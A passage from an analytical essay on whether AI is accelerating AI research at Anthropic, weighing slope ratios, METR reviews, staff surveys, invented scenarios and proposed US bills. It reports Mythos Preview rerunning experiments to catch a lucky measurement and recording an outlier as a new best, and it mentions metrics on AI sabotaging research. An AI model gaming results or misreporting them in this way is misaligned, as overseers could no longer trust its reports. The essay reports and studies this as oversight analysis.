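This calculation draws a straight line between two points, whereas Anthropic fitted lines to several models. But a fitted line has the same problem soon after a jump, when there are hardly any later models to show whether the pace has changed. Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue. It also found that the size of the bend varied a lot when it changed the data or the method, and that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

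None of this would have changed the result of a 1.5x test that ignores the cause, because even the lowest ratio passes. Under that definition, an intelligence explosion was under way by April, but Anthropic still had to ask what had caused the bend.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's first reason for ruling out a doubling caused by AI came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains it could identify. It concluded that they had made these gains without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive.

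The claim is plausible, since those models belonged to an earlier and less capable generation. But researchers can more easily say who had an idea than when they would have had it without AI. Suppose AI saves a researcher a day of coding each week, which she spends thinking, and as a result she has an important idea in March instead of May. She can truthfully say that AI didn't suggest the idea, even though AI brought it forward by two months. Anthropic's interviews could easily miss this kind of help and many small improvements that nobody would single out as a gain.

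Outsiders can't check the interviews. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more detail, and refers readers to its section on external testing. That section reports the model's results on various tests but doesn't include any reviewer's judgment of where the gains came from.

The second reason is that the bend reflects how fast Anthropic was working while it built Mythos Preview, so any speedup from AI would have come from earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview's own effect could only appear in later models.

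Anyone can check this reason, because it is a matter of logic. It is a good reply to the claim that the slope shows Mythos Preview accelerating research, but it doesn't help determine whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's progress. If an earlier Claude had doubled the pace, that would have been more worrying, because the company would have missed it.

Anthropic's third reason was that the roughly 4x productivity gain its staff reported would speed up progress by much less than 2x. Outsiders can redo this calculation with their own assumptions, but Anthropic didn't publish the elasticity it used. Anthropic's August estimate also weakened this reason.

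Fourth, in the first weeks of internal use, people reported several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

This is useful evidence against the more enthusiastic reports. But Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, which it admits could bias the result. It doesn't describe any search for contributions that people had overlooked. It didn't publish the claims, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the follow-up reduced them.

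AI may also greatly accelerate research even when the ideas come from people. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns an earlier model, considers a case where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the direction. METR thinks this could still make AI progress massively faster.

Together, the four reasons are decent evidence that AI had not doubled Anthropic's pace by April, but much weaker evidence that AI had contributed little.

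An outside test suggests why the answer might soon change. The tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem that took five insights to solve. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to find and implement those insights, judging from a simplified version of the task. The problem had a clear score and quick feedback, which suits AI unusually well. Even so, Mythos Preview seemed much better at research than the models Anthropic had used to build it.

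### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied more on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment than on any of these four reasons. The officer judged from the staff's daily use of Mythos Preview that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

To help explain this judgment, Anthropic published some of the model's failures. In one case, after making a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. In another, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing, even after asking it twice to check its facts.

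A human researcher who did this would soon lose the job. The examples show that the model is a bad replacement for a researcher, but not that it is a bad tool. Someone who works with it and catches the errors may still finish the tutorial in a fraction of the usual time.

Anthropic's survey has the same limitation. It asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. When Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents for the previous model, the numbers fell. It suspected the same would happen with these numbers, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

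METR found significant problems with the survey for that previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The survey covered 16 employees and was the main evidence in Anthropic's February risk report that the model could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% therefore had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

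Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the eleven whose answers were reassuring. METR considered this a minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but it saw no reason in the summaries it received to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

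The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key question was in a table of capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

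METR accepted the report's conclusion anyway because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that the company keeps to itself.

METR was not entirely free to criticise either, because Anthropic had the right to veto its review. Anthropic let METR publish without redactions, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details and not block a whole review.

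### What the next models showed

If Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should stay a fixed distance above the old trend, but if the pace of progress increased, they should rise further and further above it.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 AECI point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, which is about four weeks of progress at the old rate and well within the margin of error. This could mean that the old pace had returned and that Mythos Preview hadn't yet done much for its successors. It could also reflect model size, since Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and may have been a smaller model. A company can release a smaller, cheaper model after a very large one without its progress having slowed.

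In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limit of its abilities, so METR relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR judged the model to be a roughly normal step along the trend, and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

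METR depended on Anthropic even more for Mythos 5.1. According to METR (2026), its preliminary assessment in September relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an employee interview, all supplied by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks. METR had ten working days for a few tests of its own. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

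Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models. One of the unreleased models, which Anthropic calls Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz calculates is about a month of progress. It did much better on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of past problems from Anthropic's research. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

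| Model | Score on CoBench |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

A gain of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 is a lot for a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic developed Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it all the general skills the index measures. If so, AI could get much better at AI research while the company's general capability trend looked almost normal. The acceleration would appear in the index only later, when that research produced better models.

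### When the cause changes but the rate doesn't

Anthropic's August report changed the company's account of what AI was contributing. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises it, AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software.

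Anthropic was still fairly confident that human researchers, rather than AI, had caused the speed-up of 2025. But it also believed, in a passage of the report that Zinner quotes, that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

This is a reasonable story, and it creates a problem for any test that relies on the trend. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year until its researchers discover a better training method, which raises the rate to 20. After a year, they have used up the method's easy gains. Without AI, progress would fall back to 10 points a year, but AI now helps enough to keep it at 20.

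The line on a chart continues at the same slope through the second year, even though AI caused none of the acceleration at the start and causes all of it at the end. Interviews about the original discovery would still be accurate, but they would no longer establish what is causing the acceleration. A 1.5x test that ignores the cause would give the same result throughout, while the result of a causal test should change partway through, with no visible event to show when.

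Mowshowitz is sceptical of part of this, because he finds it hard to reconcile the progress he sees with a graph that implies AI hasn't accelerated it much. He thinks it is a stretch to suppose that progress is also getting harder, which would hide AI's contribution. It is less of a stretch on Anthropic's own assumptions, because the company had argued in April that the returns to research effort diminish over time. It should therefore expect to need more and more help just to keep the same pace.

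The public report also gave a more definite impression than the private one. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. A year at 1.97x produces about eleven fewer days of baseline progress than a year at 2x. Nobody can measure an acceleration that precisely, let alone AI's contribution to it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

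METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. The disagreement is therefore a small one about where a point lies within a wide margin of error.

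### How much was AI by October?

METR went further in the autumn, when its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The resulting slope ratio of 1.9x covers about a year since October 2025. Over a year, a single six-month jump would produce a ratio of about 1.5x, or somewhat more with a fitted line. The 1.9x ratio therefore suggests that Anthropic gained more than one such jump, but the evidence isn't conclusive because METR's 95% interval starts at 1.5x.

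METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account that humans started the acceleration and AI continued it. Lorica adds that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

Purchase records can show how much computing power a company added, but there are no such records for human ideas. METR had to weigh interviews against internal data and reach its conclusion by judgment.

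The 80% figure allows a rough check on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress by October. Suppose it means that AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old rate. If progress is now twice as fast, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats this calculation for the two other speed-ups that METR said would not surprise it.

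| Overall speed-up over the old rate | Speed-up without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled by October, but it was still less than twice what it would have been without AI. For AI to have doubled the rate, the overall speed-up would have to be about 2.7x. Anthropic's threshold requires both doublings, so the observed acceleration probably fell short, though a 3x speed-up would have been enough.

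Anthropic says it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. More openness would help outsiders, but it might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Even the people with the best access can't say with confidence how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI.

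### Met by expectation

Anthropic gave its latest determination in two documents that seem to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, it concluded that the model had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold.

As Zinner points out, the card and the prospectus don't conflict, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's expected progress. This is consistent with the rough calculation from METR's figures, in which AI's contribution by October was large but short of a doubling.

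METR had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September. It found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. So Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold by the other route either, which is to build a model that can replace all its researchers.

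Anthropic stated in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It removed that statement in the November amendment, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and working out what the determination implies, and that more reports will follow.

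The measured rates changed little between spring and autumn. In April, the lowest slope ratio was 1.86x, and Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. In the autumn, METR's ratio was 1.9x, and its staff thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. These figures come from different sets of models and different breakpoints, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the rate alone gave little reason to treat the two cases differently.

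Other companies may soon face the same difficulty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a joint statement signed by chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others. The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate progress. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

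The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for coding has grown a hundredfold. That shows how quickly its researchers are handing work to AI, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result. To measure the speedup, OpenAI would need to estimate how fast its models would be improving if AI weren't helping, which is the kind of estimate Anthropic and METR have struggled to make.

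## Which situations each definition catches and which it misses

Money, human ideas and AI may all have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, so we can't use the company's record to see how the four definitions would treat each cause by itself. We therefore use five invented cases, in which we can choose the cause. All five start from a field in which training computation and algorithms each contribute 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x a year.

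- A spending boom: investors buy enough chips to raise the growth of training computation to 9x a year, while algorithms improve as before.
- Harder research: the easy ideas have run out, and without AI, algorithms would improve by only 1.7x a year. AI does enough of the research to keep them improving by 3x.
- A chip slowdown: AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, or 5.2x a year, but the growth of training computation falls to 1.7x, half its old pace in logarithmic terms.
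- A new task: AI speeds up ordinary staff work by only 1.5x, but it also mass-produces training environments, which employees never did. Algorithms improve by 11.2x a year.
- A one-off jump: human researchers have one very good idea, which puts the field six months ahead, and then the old pace returns.

| Case | Total growth per year | Speed-up over the old rate | Speed-up due to AI | Labour acceleration |
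|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending boom | 27x | 1.5x | 1x | 1x |
| Harder research | 9x | 1x | 1.33x | 3.5x |
| Chip slowdown | 9x | 1x | 1.33x | 2.1x |
| New task | About 34x | 1.6x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| One-off jump | 9x after the jump | 1.5x over the first year | 1x | 1x |

The labour figures for harder research and the chip slowdown come from Greenblatt's 2026 formula, with computing power for experiments held constant.

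The overall-rate definition requires progress at 1.5 times the historical rate, and the labour definition uses the forum thread's threshold of 2x. AI doesn't reach full substitution in any of the cases. The definition that requires AI to be the cause is Anthropic's July rule with its multiple lowered from 2x to 1.5x, because at 2x it would miss every case on the threshold alone. A self-sustaining rise requires AI improving AI to make each doubling of effective compute come sooner than the last.

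Whether an alarm is right also depends on its purpose. It might be meant to warn that AI has started to speed up its own development, or that society has less time to prepare.

### The spending boom

Only the overall-rate definition is met in the spending boom. It gives a false warning of a feedback loop but correctly warns that there is less time to respond. A legislature would want that second warning, and the other three definitions don't give it.

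Such a boom would have to be enormous. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The spending boom would double that pace in logarithmic terms, to 25x a year. Large data centres take about two years to build, so the whole field probably couldn't manage this at short notice.

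A single company could come closer, because it can rent chips that others have already installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic renting all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's spending on computing power was reportedly set to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Much of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training models, but a 1.5x test is still more likely to give a false alarm when applied to one company than when applied to the world's best models.

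### Harder research and slower chips

In the scenario where research gets harder, progress continues at 9x a year, so the overall-rate definition does not trigger a warning. That is correct if the warning is about time, since society has as long to prepare as it expected. But AI has doubled the pace of software progress compared with what people could now manage alone, and only the labour definition would trigger a warning of a feedback loop.

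Someone who defines an explosion as a self-sustaining rise could reply that no warning is due, because the loop is only strong enough to keep progress steady, and a loop that never gets stronger isn't an explosion. This is reasonable, but the loop might get stronger. Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic believes its models helped to keep its faster trend going, which suggests that research there has already become harder, or something similar has happened.

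The chip slowdown looks the same on a chart of capabilities, but here a shortage of new computing power hides AI's contribution. If that contribution keeps growing, progress will eventually meet the overall-rate definition, but later than it should. If training computation were still growing 3x a year, software progress would have to reach twice its old pace for an overall speed-up of 1.5x. After the slowdown it has to reach 2.5 times its old pace, which on Greenblatt's formula raises the labour acceleration required from 3.5x to 5.3x. If the software speed-up started at 1.5x and doubled every year, progress would meet the definition after about nine months with the slowdown, instead of five without it.

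This case may be the most realistic of the five, because there are signs that growth in computing power will slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, so the logarithmic growth rate has already halved.

Training computation hasn't slowed to match, because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025. Two companies that start with 20% and keep growing 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

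Once they run out of other people's chips to take over, they can grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. For them to keep growing 4x a year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Training runs also can't get longer forever. Epoch AI found that their length has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, leading models will reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

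The forecasts don't all agree. Epoch AI's dashboard still says the trends in computing power will likely continue through 2030, and its newsletter notes that little data exists on the training computation of closed models since early 2025. But if training computation grew only 2.5x a year, as chip sales now do, its pace would fall to about 57% of what it is now, close to the halving in the chip slowdown. A 1.5x test with a historical baseline would then become harder to pass just as AI took over more of the research.

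### The new task and the one-off jump

The 1.5x test was meant for cases like the new task, and it handles this one well. The overall-rate alarm gives the right result for both purposes. The labour alarm does not go off, because staff work only 1.5 times as fast. The causal definition also works if the company counts making training environments as research or engineering, but it wouldn't work at Anthropic's actual multiple of 2x.

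Even if the loop is real, a test for a self-sustaining rise would take six or seven months to confirm it, because effective compute now doubles about every ten weeks and the test requires three doublings, each faster than the last. Until then, nobody could tell whether better AI keeps making better environments or the company has had a single large gain from making many of them.

The one-off jump meets only the overall-rate definition, and can keep meeting it for a year before the measured speed-up falls below 1.5x. This gives a false warning of a feedback loop and exaggerates how little time there is to respond. In the three years it takes to pass a law, the field makes three and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, whereas a lasting 1.5x speed-up would bring four and a half.

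Some speed-ups last for years and still fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated estimates, predicts that the roughly twofold speed-up in time horizons since 2024 will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable fraction of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can easily increase that share tenfold, but one that already uses half can't. So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in Epoch AI's index, where the top scores have continued to rise in a straight line.

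The table gives the verdicts for both purposes. "Absent" means that an alarm was needed and didn't come.

| Case | Purpose of the alarm | Overall rate | Research labour | Rate with AI as cause | Self-sustaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending boom | Feedback loop | False | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Spending boom | Less time | Right | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harder research | Feedback loop | Absent | Right | Absent | Absent |
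| Harder research | Less time | None needed | False | None needed | None needed |
| Chip slowdown | Feedback loop | Late | Right, but only just | Late | Late |
| Chip slowdown | Less time | None needed | False | None needed | None needed |
| New task | Feedback loop | Right | Absent | Right | Late |
| New task | Less time | Right | Absent | Right | Late |
| One-off jump | Feedback loop | False | None needed | None needed | None needed |
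| One-off jump | Less time | Exaggerated | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The overall rate is a good warning about time but a poor warning of a feedback loop, which it gets right only in the case of the new task. The labour definition is the best at detecting a loop, but the cases make it look better than it would be in practice, because they stipulate a labour acceleration that nobody can measure well. In the spring of 2026, estimates of that acceleration for Anthropic ranged from about 1.5x to 4x, a range wide enough that it would reverse almost any of the labour definition's verdicts.

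A correct warning can also come late. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, but METR thinks it plausible that the models the company had on 15 July had already crossed it. If so, the warning came almost four months late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that timeline, a four-month delay would take up a large part of the time available.

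### Combining the measures

The forum thread required only one of its two tests to be met. Each of these five cases meets exactly one, so that rule includes all of them and a rule requiring both would include none, which means neither rule distinguishes between the cases.

It is more informative to keep the measures separate and look at the pattern. Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 metrics that could help. Some of them track the possible cause of a speed-up, which is how much of the research AI is doing. They include:

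- the capital share of research spending, meaning the percentage of a company's research budget that goes on computing power and not on staff or other costs
- the distribution of computing power, especially how much goes to running AI for the company's own researchers
- how researchers spend their time, which software could record by using AI to classify what is on their screens
- the number of researchers, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval

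The clearest measure of effects is compute efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. Staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks are less clearly measures of effects. Several other metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and how many defects people miss in AI-written work.

A single metric isn't enough, because the capital share can rise from a spending boom as well as from automation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing power, a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train bigger models, the share rises to 89%, although AI has taken over none of the research. Even a 30% rise in the price of computing power, roughly what Epoch AI reports for 2026, would raise the share from 80% to 84%. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how computing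 power is divided between training and running AI.

Changes in how researchers spend their time are harder to confuse with the effects of more money. If people stop writing code and start directing AI and checking its output, AI has probably taken over some of their work. But time-tracking software can't record someone thinking about a problem on a walk, and the figures may change because the company has changed its priorities. The figures would also show little of the new task, since no employee used to spend time on it.

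Compute efficiency would reveal the chip slowdown, because the yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given score would rise from 67% to 81% even though overall progress looked normal. But it can't show whether AI or people found the improvements, and growth in computation can distort it. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. A spending boom could therefore make an existing algorithm look better just because it was used in larger models.

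Together, these measures would produce a different pattern in each case.

| Measure | Tracks | Spending boom | Harder research | Chip slowdown | New task | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Effect | Faster | Steady | Steady | Faster | Briefly faster |
| Compute efficiency | Effect | Steady | Steady | Faster | Faster | Briefly faster |
| Capital share | Cause | Rises | Rises | Unclear | Rises | Steady |
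| Share of computing power that runs AI for researchers | Cause | Steady or falls | Rises | Rises | Rises | Steady |
| Time spent directing and checking AI | Cause | Steady | Rises | Rises | Rises a little | Steady |

Real data would be much messier than this, and several causes could operate at once. A company could still set a different response for each kind of measure. If the capability index rose faster, the company would have to test more often, whatever the cause. If the measures of automation rose, it would have to check what AI systems were doing to its code, even if the index was steady.

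Most of these metrics lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues admit. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside organisations check the figures.

### What would trigger the law?

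None of the three main proposals in the US Congress uses the rate of AI progress as its trigger.

The broadest definition comes from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by capability. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

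The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This comes closer to a rate of progress, but it still describes what a system can do, and the bill gives no multiple or baseline for the acceleration. An AI could have this capacity while a chip shortage kept the overall rate of progress from rising.

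Reason notes that people could dispute whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The word "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so by their account companies have already passed the trigger. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the broader bill.

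Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would use a process as its trigger. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. Which models the ban covers would depend heavily on how the final text defines self-improvement. If an AI writes the training code and an employee approves each change, it isn't obvious whether the model is improving itself or the employee is improving it with a tool.

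The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would require disclosure and testing without banning anything. It would apply when a developer agrees to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test a leading model before release. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how much AI contributed to the research behind the model, including an estimate of how much of that work it did without human review. The government would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself.

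The Office of Rep. George Whitesides complains in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the government can't reliably track how fast AI companies' internal capabilities are accelerating. But most of the information the bill would collect concerns the cause of an acceleration, not its speed. That information would probably reveal the cases of harder research and the chip slowdown, where AI does much of the work but the trend doesn't change. It would be less useful in a spending boom.

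A rise in the rate of AI progress would be a strange trigger for a criminal ban. If the law applied to progress in the world's best model, one company's chip order could speed up progress enough to make a rival's staff guilty of a crime. Nobody could be sure that progress had passed 1.5 times its earlier rate until months afterwards, and Sanders and Casar's bill carries sentences of up to 20 years. A rate would be a more workable trigger for a duty to test models more often or report more data, because a company that complied unnecessarily would lose only some time and money.
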